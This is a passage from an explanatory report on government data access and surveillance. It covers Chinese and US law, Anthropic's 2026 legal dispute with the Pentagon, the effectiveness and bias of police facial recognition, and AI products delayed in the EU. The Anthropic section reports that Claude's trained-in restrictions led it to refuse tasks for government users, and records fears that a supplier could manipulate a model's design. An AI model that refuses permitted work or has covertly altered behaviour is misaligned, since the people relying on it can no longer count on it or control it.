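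In Shenzhen, the nurse's phone company and her chat app would have a general duty to help the state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security bodies, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when these bodies need data for national security or a criminal investigation. Under the anti-terrorism law, telecoms and internet companies must also provide technical access and help with decryption.

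These statutes contain limits. Intelligence officers must act according to law, respect human rights and not exceed their powers. Requests under the Data Security Law need "strict" approval. The Criminal Procedure Law allows covert technical surveillance only for serious crimes, under renewable three-month approvals. The Personal Information Protection Law forbids state bodies from collecting more than their legal duties require.

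The main weakness of China's limits on government data requests is that the police and security agencies approve their own requests, so no independent judge decides whether a person's messages are relevant to a case. American companies have sometimes fought demands in court. Yahoo secretly challenged a surveillance order in 2007 and lost, and in 2016 Apple resisted an order to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone until the FBI dropped the case. Chinese companies have no comparable procedure with a realistic chance of success.

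However, Chinese companies do not always comply. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent were refusing to give customers' loan data to a state-backed credit-scoring company. That was a commercial dispute with financial regulators, and resisting the security services would be much riskier. Outsiders cannot measure how often the security services ask for data, because neither the services nor the companies publish figures.

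### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American suppliers can refuse the state more openly, as Anthropic did in 2026. The company, which makes the Claude models, had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for these agencies were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

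The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the weapons uses, and that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

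The surveillance argument depends on the gaps described above. An agency can lawfully buy Americans' location data, search stored messages for an American's name and combine both with plate records. Analysts working by hand could do this for only a few people. Permitting "all lawful uses" would let an agency use a model to do it for everyone, to the extent the law allows.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation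 as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March.

### The government's argument

The government's best argument is that elected officials should decide how much surveillance to allow, because voters can remove them but cannot remove the head of an AI company. If the law on purchased data is too loose, Congress can tighten it for every agency and supplier, whereas a company's terms bind only its own customers and the company can change them. "Mass surveillance" also has no settled legal definition, so the supplier's interpretation of its contract would affect what the military may do.

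A practical argument for this is that a commander who relies on a model during an attack has to know that it will not refuse. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. A dispute had also arisen over whether the terms allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. The majority wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

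Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the judges that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Letting one contract expire would not have solved the problem, since other contractors had built Claude into products they supplied to the military. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

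### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. She accepted that the department may choose any AI supplier, but not that it could impose such broad penalties on one it had rejected.

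Lin also found little evidence of a security risk. Anthropic could not see, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and could enforce its terms only by contract. The refusals the government complained about occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix them. Amodei had told the department that he had no objection to the military operation. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

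On 25 September the Washington court ruled 2 to 1 for the government on the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He rejected the retaliation claim because of the timing (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025 and acted against the company only after it refused the contract term.

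Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute did not authorise the action. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the government could simply decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
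| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026 |
| View of the motive | Punishment for criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Effect | Strikes down one designation, Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |

The wording of the statutes explains part of the conflict. It is hard to call an American supplier negotiating a contract an "adversary", but "any person" plainly includes one. It is still unclear whether openly building limits into a product counts as manipulating it. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the Washington majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe different threats.

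The courts also disagreed about the facts, partly because they were considering different risks. Lin's evidence is strong against the idea that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle, but weaker against the possibility that a model will refuse an order in a situation nobody tested. However, the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model. The risk of an unexpected refusal is therefore a good reason to test every supplier's model and keep a backup, but a poor reason to exclude only one supplier.

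In early December 2026 neither case was clearly over. On 13 October, Anthropic had asked the full Washington court to rehear its case (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In California, the government was expected to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios, 2026). Until a higher court intervenes, other agencies and companies can deal with Anthropic, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work.

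### What rival suppliers agreed to

Hegseth had told Anthropic that many of the department's other vendors had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its technology for all lawful purposes, and said that existing law, its own safety controls and its staff with security clearances would prevent mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In a leaked memo to his employees, Amodei called these protections "safety theater".

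After public criticism, OpenAI said in early March that it had added a clause barring the department from intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The clause addresses the data broker gap and goes further than current law. But the word "intentionally" leaves more room for incidental surveillance, because agencies that target foreigners under Section 702 also collect Americans' messages.

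Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard in February. In April, The Information reported that Google had agreed to allow use of its models for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

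Both courts accepted that a supplier can refuse to sell for a use that the law allows. The refusal has limited effect when competitors will sell instead. A supplier that wins a restriction in its contract may still be unable to enforce it. Anthropic, for example, could not see what the department asked Claude to do. A supplier could enforce a limit more reliably by training the model to refuse, but the Washington majority counted that kind of built-in restriction as evidence of a security risk.

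## What surveillance achieves and what it costs

Whether an agency wants to buy location records or scan a crowd, it usually argues that people must give up some privacy to be safer. For a system that watches everyone in order to find a few, that argument has three premises:

- The system catches offenders and so makes people safer.
- No less intrusive method would do as well.
- The harm to everyone else is small.

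The effects of surveillance are easiest to check for live facial recognition, because police forces publish their results and laboratories test the software. Intelligence agencies publish far less.

### Arrests and crime in Croydon

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, ran live facial recognition from fixed cameras at both ends of the high street in Croydon, south London. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the pilot with 173 arrests, including those of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. Overall crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier.

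The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people. One woman had been at large for more than 20 years, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

The fall in crime is much weaker evidence, because a before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without the cameras. Crime may have been falling across London anyway. The police chose Croydon partly because it was a hotspot, and places with unusually high crime in one year often have less the next, even if the police change nothing. Every operation also put extra officers on the street, who may deter thieves without any software, and some offenders may have moved a few streets away.

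An evaluator could deal with most of these problems by tracking a similar town centre that had no cameras. If crime there had fallen by 8%, the cameras could explain only about 2.5 points of Croydon's 10.5% fall. Neither the Home Office nor the police gave such a comparison.

The cameras also ran for only about 100 hours, based on 173 arrests at one every 35 minutes. That is roughly 2% of the six months. The pilot could still have cut crime by a tenth if the people arrested were prolific offenders, but that would be a large effect for so few hours of use.

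A trial on London's railways suggests another explanation. The British Transport Police began scanning passengers' faces in February 2026, using a watchlist limited to serious offences. Six months later, no alert had led to a confirmed match (Jaffer, 2026, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*). Crime still fell during the operations, which the force attributed to its wider policing and the extra officers, and the same could be true of Croydon. By late September the trial had cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests from the technology (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*).

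Immigration officers had no more success at the Welsh port of Holyhead. In February they used facial recognition to check thousands of ferry passengers against a list of 6,535 suspected offenders and found none of them, according to The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches*. The software seems to lead to many arrests in places where many wanted people pass the cameras, and almost none elsewhere.

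### Studies with a comparison group

In *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues studied 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020. Police forces adopted facial recognition in different years, so the researchers could compare the change in violence in cities that had adopted it with the change over the same period in cities that had not. Homicide and felony violence fell more in the adopting cities, and most in the early adopters. The researchers found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences.

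This is a much better design than Croydon's, because a national fall in crime would affect both groups of cities. But a police force that buys facial recognition may also be buying licence plate readers or hiring analysts, and their effects are hard to separate. American police in those years mostly used the technology to identify people from pictures, so the study provides little evidence about scanning crowds.

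An earlier study by Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, had a less favourable result. It compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and linked police use of facial recognition to more arrests of Black people and fewer of white people. Both findings could be true, since the later one concerns only violent offences. The earlier study is weaker evidence of cause and effect because it covers a single year, so the cities that used the technology may have differed from the others before they adopted it.

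British evaluations of live scanning offer less evidence that it reduces crime. Cardiff University researchers who assessed 69 trials by South Wales Police could not quantify any effect on crime prevention, according to Computer Weekly's account of a review by the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li. In Essex, a Cambridge University study found no noticeable impact on crime during or after deployments, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

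So the evidence that live scanning leads to arrests is strong, and the evidence that it reduces crime is thin.

### Whether something less intrusive would work as well

Police can also look for wanted people at their homes, follow up tips or search recordings after a crime. Comparing these methods with live scanning requires the number of arrests per hour of police work. The Metropolitan Police published arrests per hour of camera time, which doesn't count the hours worked by officers standing beside the cameras. Big Brother Watch objected that the figures "mask the many officer hours behind each arrest".

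If 15 officers had worked for all 100 hours in Croydon, for example, each arrest would have taken about nine officer-hours. That might still be less time than ordinary methods take, since a detective could easily spend a day looking for one person who has moved house and changed phones. Ordinary methods also sometimes fail or aren't tried, as with the woman who avoided arrest for 20 years. On the other hand, 61% of the offences linked to the Croydon arrests had been committed in Croydon, so many of the people were probably local and some might have been found at home. On the railways, officers made at least 13 arrests without a match.

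Detroit offers a partial test of face searches that use still pictures. Its police tightened their rules after a lawsuit and made only nine such searches in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Homicides in the city kept falling, but they were also falling in most large American cities, so this is no better as evidence than the figures from Croydon.

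No one seems to have compared similar police teams working the same number of hours, one with cameras and one with a list of addresses. Until someone does, police can fairly say that live scanning is convenient, but not that it is necessary.

### How many alerts are false

When a system looks for a few people in a large crowd, even a small error rate can produce more false alerts than true ones. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The software detects 90% of those on the list and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. It will produce 9 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so more than half of its alerts will be wrong. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, there will be about 100 false alerts, and only about one alert in 12 will be right.

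The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of 401 volunteers walking past police cameras among ordinary crowds in London and Cardiff. At a threshold that police have used, the software detected 89% of the people on its list. The laboratory calculated that it would wrongly flag about one person in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000 faces, and one in 57,000 with a list of 1,800.

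| 100,000 people pass, 10 of them listed | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: 90% detected, 1 in 10,000 wrongly flagged | 9 | 10 | About half |
| Invented: 90% detected, 1 in 1,000 wrongly flagged | 9 | 100 | 1 in 12 |
| Laboratory test, watchlist of 18,000 | 9 | 18 | 1 in 3 |
| Laboratory test, watchlist of 1,800 | 9 | 2 | 5 in 6 |

Police report far fewer false alerts than this. The Metropolitan Police, which uses different software, counted 10 false alerts in more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, or about one in 300,000 (the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*). At that rate, the example's crowd of 100,000 would probably produce none. Wanted people are also more common in some places than the example assumes. In Croydon, police arrested about 37 people for every 100,000 who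 walked past. So the objection that most alerts will be false is weak against the way London's police use live scanning now.

The objection is much stronger against very large databases, because each search involves many more comparisons. At the threshold the laboratory used for its main results, checking people against a database of 18 million faces would wrongly flag roughly one person in six. American immigration agents search hundreds of millions of images, which makes false matches much harder to avoid, though a stricter threshold and closer pictures can reduce them.

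Police results also cannot show how many wanted people the software misses, since nobody knows who walked past undetected, so researchers need volunteers to measure this. Essex Police commissioned studies from both the National Physical Laboratory and Cambridge, according to the force's *LFR understanding the results* (2026). The software correctly identified just over half of the people on the watchlist in the Cambridge study, compared with 89% in the laboratory's, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. Part of the reason may be that the laboratory's volunteers were told to walk through the camera's field of view without looking down at their phones.

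### Differences by race and sex

Software that is accurate on average can still make most of its mistakes with one group of people. In the laboratory's test, the differences between groups depended on the threshold. At a threshold of 50 and with a list of 18,000, the software would wrongly flag about one Black woman in 375, while no white woman in the test triggered a false alert. National guidance suggests a rate below one in 1,000.

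At the stricter setting of 55, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups and judged the software equitable. But only three volunteers triggered false alerts at that setting, all of them Black or Asian. With so few errors, a real difference would be hard to detect.

Results from street use are similar. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that four of the six people the software misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the sample. The software was also more likely to correctly identify Black people on the watchlist than others on it. Black people were therefore more likely than white people to be stopped, whether or not they were on the watchlist.

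In London, eight of the Metropolitan Police's 10 false alerts concerned Black people. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the share was 40%, eight or more of the 10 false alerts would concern Black people by chance only about once in 80 times. The result would be unremarkable only if the share was about half. Black people make up about 14% of London's population.

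The largest measured gap is in searches of recordings and still pictures. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software that British police use to search their national database and found false positive rates of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people, according to the technology news site DIGIT. These rates came from a lower accuracy setting (Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*). The Home Office responded by buying new software, and in November 2026 it said forces could start using an unbiased algorithm from 2027.

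### Wrongful stops and arrests

Most false alerts from live cameras do little harm. Of the 10 people wrongly flagged in London, four were never stopped, and officers spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The Metropolitan Police says it has never arrested anyone because of a false live alert. Shaun Thompson, whom officers stopped in February 2024 after a false match, called the experience "intimidating" and "aggressive". He and Big Brother Watch took the force to court and lost (Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*).

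The worst documented cases come from searches of still pictures. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched his old driving licence photograph to a blurry image of a man stealing watches. In 2023 the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. By January 2025 The Washington Post had found at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States. In most of them, police had skipped basic checks, such as looking into the suspect's alibi.

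The difference is mostly in what happens after the match. An officer beside a live camera can ask for identification and correct a false match in minutes. A detective who gets a wrong name from a database may spend weeks building a case around it, and may show the photograph to a witness who picks out the same lookalike. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams addressed this problem by requiring independent evidence before an arrest. It also required an audit of the force's cases since 2017, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet.

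### What people stop doing when they are watched

Surveillance can also harm people the software never flags, if they avoid lawful activities because someone might be watching. Researchers call this a *chilling effect*. It is hard to measure because nobody records when people decide not to join a march or read a page.

The clearest data on how surveillance affects reading come from the months around Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), Jonathon Penney tracked traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects for 32 months. Views fell abruptly after the disclosures, by 20% to 30% depending on the measure, and kept declining. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no similar change. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker examined 282 Google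 search terms in 11 countries. After the disclosures, searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government fell by a few per cent.

Both studies measured what people did rather than what they said they would do. But both compare behavior before and after a single event, and although the comparison groups help, other news in the same months could have affected interest in terrorism.

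Elizabeth Stoycheff tested how surveillance affects speech in a small experiment, *Under Surveillance* (2016). She showed 255 Americans a made-up Facebook post about air strikes and reminded some of them that the government monitors online activity. Among people who thought surveillance was justified, those who had seen the reminder were less willing to give an opinion when they believed that most others disagreed with them. This fits poorly with the common argument that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear, since it was people who accepted surveillance who became more cautious.

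Most evidence on whether surveillance deters protest comes from asking people what they would do. In a 2019 survey of about 1,100 Londoners by the London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent advisory group, 38% of those aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live facial recognition. People often don't do what they say in surveys, and crowds attended Budapest Pride in 2025 despite the threat of facial recognition. The effect may be different in China, where Martin Beraja and colleagues have linked police purchases of facial recognition to fewer later protests.

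Dense surveillance can do damage that lasts for decades. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), compared neighbouring East German counties where the Stasi, the secret police, had recruited different numbers of informers. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted others less, voted less and earned less. Informers differ from cameras, and Stasi surveillance was far more extensive than a van in Croydon for a few hours a week, so the study is better evidence of what a state could do with these tools than of what British police do with them.

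### Public opinion in China, Germany, Britain and the United States

Acceptance of facial recognition differs greatly between countries. Genia Kostka, Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel surveyed more than 6,000 internet users in four countries for *Between Security and Convenience* (2021). About 67% of Chinese respondents accepted the technology, compared with 50% in Britain, 48% in the United States and 38% in Germany.

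One reason to doubt the Chinese figure is that people may hide their views from a pollster because they fear the consequences. Researchers can use a *list experiment* to estimate how many do so. They show half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, and ask only how many statements each person agrees with. If the averages are 2.10 and 2.75, about 65% of people agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody has had to say which statements they agree with.

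Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used this method in China in *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (2019) and found that direct questions overstated support for the government by about 25 percentage points. If direct questions overstated support for facial recognition by the same amount, Chinese support would be about 42%, which is lower than in Britain. This is only an illustration, because facial recognition is a much less dangerous subject than the Communist Party.

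The other reason is that censorship affects what people know. Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao surveyed 750 Chinese students about the country's social credit systems, which reward and punish people and companies for their conduct (*Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, 2022). Students who learned that the state could use these systems for repression supported them less. So even an honest answer can depend on what the state has allowed people to read.

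Surveys in democracies have their own problems, mainly with wording. In a survey by the London mayor's policing office, 85% of respondents backed live facial recognition for finding serious criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk. In a 2026 poll commissioned by a facial verification company, 70% of Londoners supported some police use, but more than half said it should happen only with a clear public benefit and strong safeguards, and two-thirds worried that errors could lead to the arrest of innocent people (Jaffer). Most people seem to want the police to catch serious criminals and also want limits on the technology, so pollsters can get a large majority for either by choosing what to ask about.

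### Designs that protect privacy

Some technical choices reduce the harm to bystanders with little loss of effectiveness for the police. The one that loses the least is a stricter threshold for alerts. When the National Physical Laboratory raised the threshold from 55 to 63, false alerts in the test fell from seven to none, while the detection rate fell only from 89% to 83%.

British police already normally delete face templates immediately if they do not match the watchlist, and the Metropolitan Police also deletes the watchlist after each operation. Deleting the templates prevents officers from using them later to trace who attended a march. But national guidance lets police keep the ordinary video for up to 31 days, and they could run face recognition on it afterwards. Passers-by also have to trust that the deletion happens, so it may do little to reduce chilling effects.

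**On-device matching** keeps the data on one piece of equipment. When a phone verifies its owner, the biometric template never has to leave the phone, so there is no central database for hackers to steal or for the police to demand. This removes most of the privacy conflict for verification. A street camera that does its own matching still checks every passer-by against a police list. Fewer copies of the data exist, but the scan is just as intrusive and makes the same errors.

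Shorter watchlists produce proportionally fewer false alerts, but whether the remaining alerts are more reliable depends on how the police choose the names. If a force cut a list from 18,000 to 1,800 at random, it would lose nine-tenths of both its false and true alerts, and two alerts in three would still be wrong. If it kept the people most likely to walk past that camera, most alerts would be right.

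A short list of serious offenders is the easiest to justify to the other people being scanned, but it may find nobody. The railway police scanned half a million faces against such a list and found no one. In Croydon, 37 of the 173 arrests were for breaches of court-imposed conditions, and the list also included people wanted by the courts for old offences. If live scanning gets most of its results from long lists like Croydon's, the police would lose most of the arrests by limiting it to the most serious cases.

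## Products released late, changed or withheld by country

Police forces can buy facial recognition, and the public can get chatbots, only from companies willing to offer them in their country. American technology companies have repeatedly held AI products back from the EU and blamed its laws, and critics conclude that strict rules keep AI out. That conclusion holds if the rules add cost or legal risk, the company can leave out one market while serving the others, and the cost is greater than what the company would gain by releasing there.

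The third condition is the hardest to check from outside. Suppose a company expects an AI assistant to earn €20 million a month in the EU, and its lawyers need four months to clear it, so waiting would lose €80 million in revenue. If launching without the review carries a 5% chance of a €1 billion fine, the expected fine is €50 million, and the company launches at once. If the chance is 10%, the expected fine is €100 million, and it waits. Legal uncertainty can therefore delay a product that nobody has banned, but a company would stay away for good only if the risk remained high after the review.

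### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

Apple's cases are the best documented, and Apple blames them on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), not the AI Act or the GDPR. The DMA is an EU competition law that puts extra duties on very large platforms, or *gatekeepers*. According to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, Apple must give other companies' products free access to the same iPhone and iPad operating system features that its own products use. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches.

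In June 2024 Apple said that uncertainty over the DMA would keep Apple Intelligence, its first set of generative AI features, off EU iPhones that year. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, replied that Apple was openly admitting to disabling competition. The features reached American iPhones in October 2024 and EU ones in April 2025 (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Live translation through Apple's AirPods earphones launched in September 2025 and reached the EU that December. The DMA did not change during either delay.

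The latest case is Siri AI, a rebuilt version of Apple's voice assistant. On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that EU iPhones and iPads would not get it with that autumn's software, and gave no later date. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that the regulators' reading of the DMA would force it to let any assistant read messages, make purchases and act inside other apps without enough protection. Apple had designed an intermediary program, the Trusted System Agent, to give rival assistants the same abilities safely. The Commission refused Apple's offer to introduce it over 18 months.

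Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, replied the next day that nothing in the DMA stopped Apple from launching new products. He said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). The Commission also says an exemption would have been illegal and might have entrenched Apple's position in a new market.

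Apple wanted to launch Siri AI first and open the iPhone to rival assistants over the following year and a half, whereas the Commission wanted rivals to have equal access from the start. So the DMA did not ban Siri AI, but it did rule out the launch Apple preferred.

EU customers can use Siri AI on a Mac because the Commission has not designated the Mac's operating system under the DMA. The GDPR and the AI Act apply equally to Macs and phones, so neither can explain the difference in availability. The Mac also weakens Apple's security argument, since Mac owners have long been able to install software from almost anywhere and give it wide access to their files.

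Apple has reasons to exaggerate, since it asked the Commission to repeal the DMA in a September 2025 submission (Apple, 2025). *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, sees the delay as an attempt to pressure Brussels. Apple has also backed down before. In February 2024 it said complying with the DMA meant removing web apps from the home screens of EU iPhones, but it dropped the plan two weeks later, after talks with the Commission.

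Siri AI may also have been delayed because it was not ready. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) points out that even the test version lacked many languages, and argues that Apple could have launched in the EU without some extras, as Google does with its Gemini assistant. Missing languages could explain a delay in Germany but not in Ireland, where most people speak English.

The dispute has since cooled. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, spoke to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, on 30 June (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). By October Apple was describing its work with the EU as constructive, although it was not selling HomeView, its new home tablet with a speaker, there (Schwuchow (2026), in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*). On 2 November EU iPhones still lacked Siri AI, which mobiFlip guessed would arrive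 in spring 2027.

Google faces a similar demand. In January 2026 the Commission began specifying how Google must let rival AI services do what Gemini can do on Android phones, such as sending an email or ordering food through other apps. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, expected a binding decision by 27 July. Google had not withdrawn Gemini from European phones in the meantime, so a gatekeeper's duties do not always lead it to withhold a product.

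The benefits Europeans get in return are harder to identify. Markeviciute (2026), in *The EU’s Digital Markets Act*, criticizes the Commission for repeatedly changing what it expects of gatekeepers and for omitting a quantified comparison of costs and benefits from its three-year review of the law. The Commission can point to some gains in competition. For example, Mozilla reported that use of its Firefox browser on iPhones roughly doubled in France and Germany after the DMA made Apple offer users a choice of browser. No comparable figure exists yet for AI assistants.

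### Meta AI and the Llama licences

Meta delayed launching its assistant, Meta AI, in the EU and blamed privacy law. In June 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead privacy regulator in the EU, asked the company to postpone training AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta said that without this data it could offer only a second-rate product. The assistant had been available in the United States since September 2023 and reached Britain in October 2024.

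Meta AI arrived in the EU in March 2025, limited to text chat. Meta said it had not trained the underlying model on EU users' data, and it began training on their posts only that May. The reason Meta had given for the delay therefore did not prevent a launch, although the company may have been hoping for a better product or a friendlier regulator.

Meta also restricted some of its Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. In July 2024 it told the news site Axios that it would not release its upcoming *multimodal* models, which handle pictures as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Axios reported that the problem was the GDPR's effect on training data rather than the AI Act. Meta still planned to release the models in the UK, where data protection law is almost the same, so its concern was as much about how European regulators would apply the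 rules as about the rules themselves.

The licence for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models, released in September 2024, gives no rights to people who live in the EU or companies based there, except as users of finished products that contain the models. A Dutch hospital may therefore buy American software built on these models to sort its scans, but a Dutch company may not use them to build such software. All the Llama 4 models released in April 2025 accept images, so the exclusion covers all of them.

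Companies find it harder to keep published model weights out of a country than to block an online service there. A student in Rotterdam can download a copy that someone else has posted, and Meta is unlikely to notice. Meta's licence mainly affects firms whose lawyers or investors would object to a breach. The licences of some Hunyuan models from Tencent, a Chinese company, exclude more places, namely the EU, the UK and South Korea.

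### Late arrivals, and what happened in Britain and Switzerland

The clearest example of a regulator delaying a chatbot is Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. Google opened Bard to users in the US and the UK in March 2023 and in May extended it to about 180 countries and territories, but not to the EU. In June the Irish regulator said that Google had told it of an imminent EU launch without providing enough information about privacy. Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July, after adding explanations and controls for users. The regulator's objection delayed the launch by about a month, but Google had already kept Bard out of the EU for longer than that without any order to do so.

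Neither Britain nor Switzerland applies the AI Act, so their release dates help to separate its effect from other causes.

| Product | United States | United Kingdom | Switzerland | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Anthropic's chatbot | July 2023 | July 2023 | May 2024 | May 2024 |
| AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results | May 2024 | August 2024 | March 2025 | March 2025, in eight countries |
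| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode | September 2024 | By October 2024 | October 2024 | October 2024 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | October 2024, in American English | October 2024, in American English | April 2025 |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

The Swiss waited as long as EU residents for four of these five products. Switzerland has its own data protection law, similar to the GDPR, but the DMA and the AI Act do not apply there. Companies probably find it easier to include Switzerland in a single European launch. If so, EU law can delay products in a country that has no say in it, though some of the delay may come from the order in which companies translate and test their products.

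Apple Intelligence is the exception, and its release is consistent with a delay caused by a law specific to the EU. In October 2024, iPhone users in Switzerland, which is outside the EU, could use it by switching their phones to American English, but users in France could not.

The AI Act explains little in the table. It bans none of these products, and its duties for general-purpose models started only after all five had reached the EU. The Act's ban on reading emotions, which some commentators blamed for the delay to Advanced Voice Mode, did not yet apply at the time and covers only workplaces and schools. Companies may have been preparing for the Act early, but none needed approval under it to release these products.

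Sometimes a company keeps a product on the market but removes a feature. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026 over sexualised images, an issue Japan's government had also raised with X. X then said it would stop Grok from generating pictures of real people in underwear and similar clothing where this was illegal. Companies also sometimes withdraw more than a law requires. Markeviciute notes that Meta and Google responded to EU rules on political advertising in 2025 by restricting political ads in the EU instead of trying to meet the new transparency requirements.

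### Why leading American models are not on offer in China

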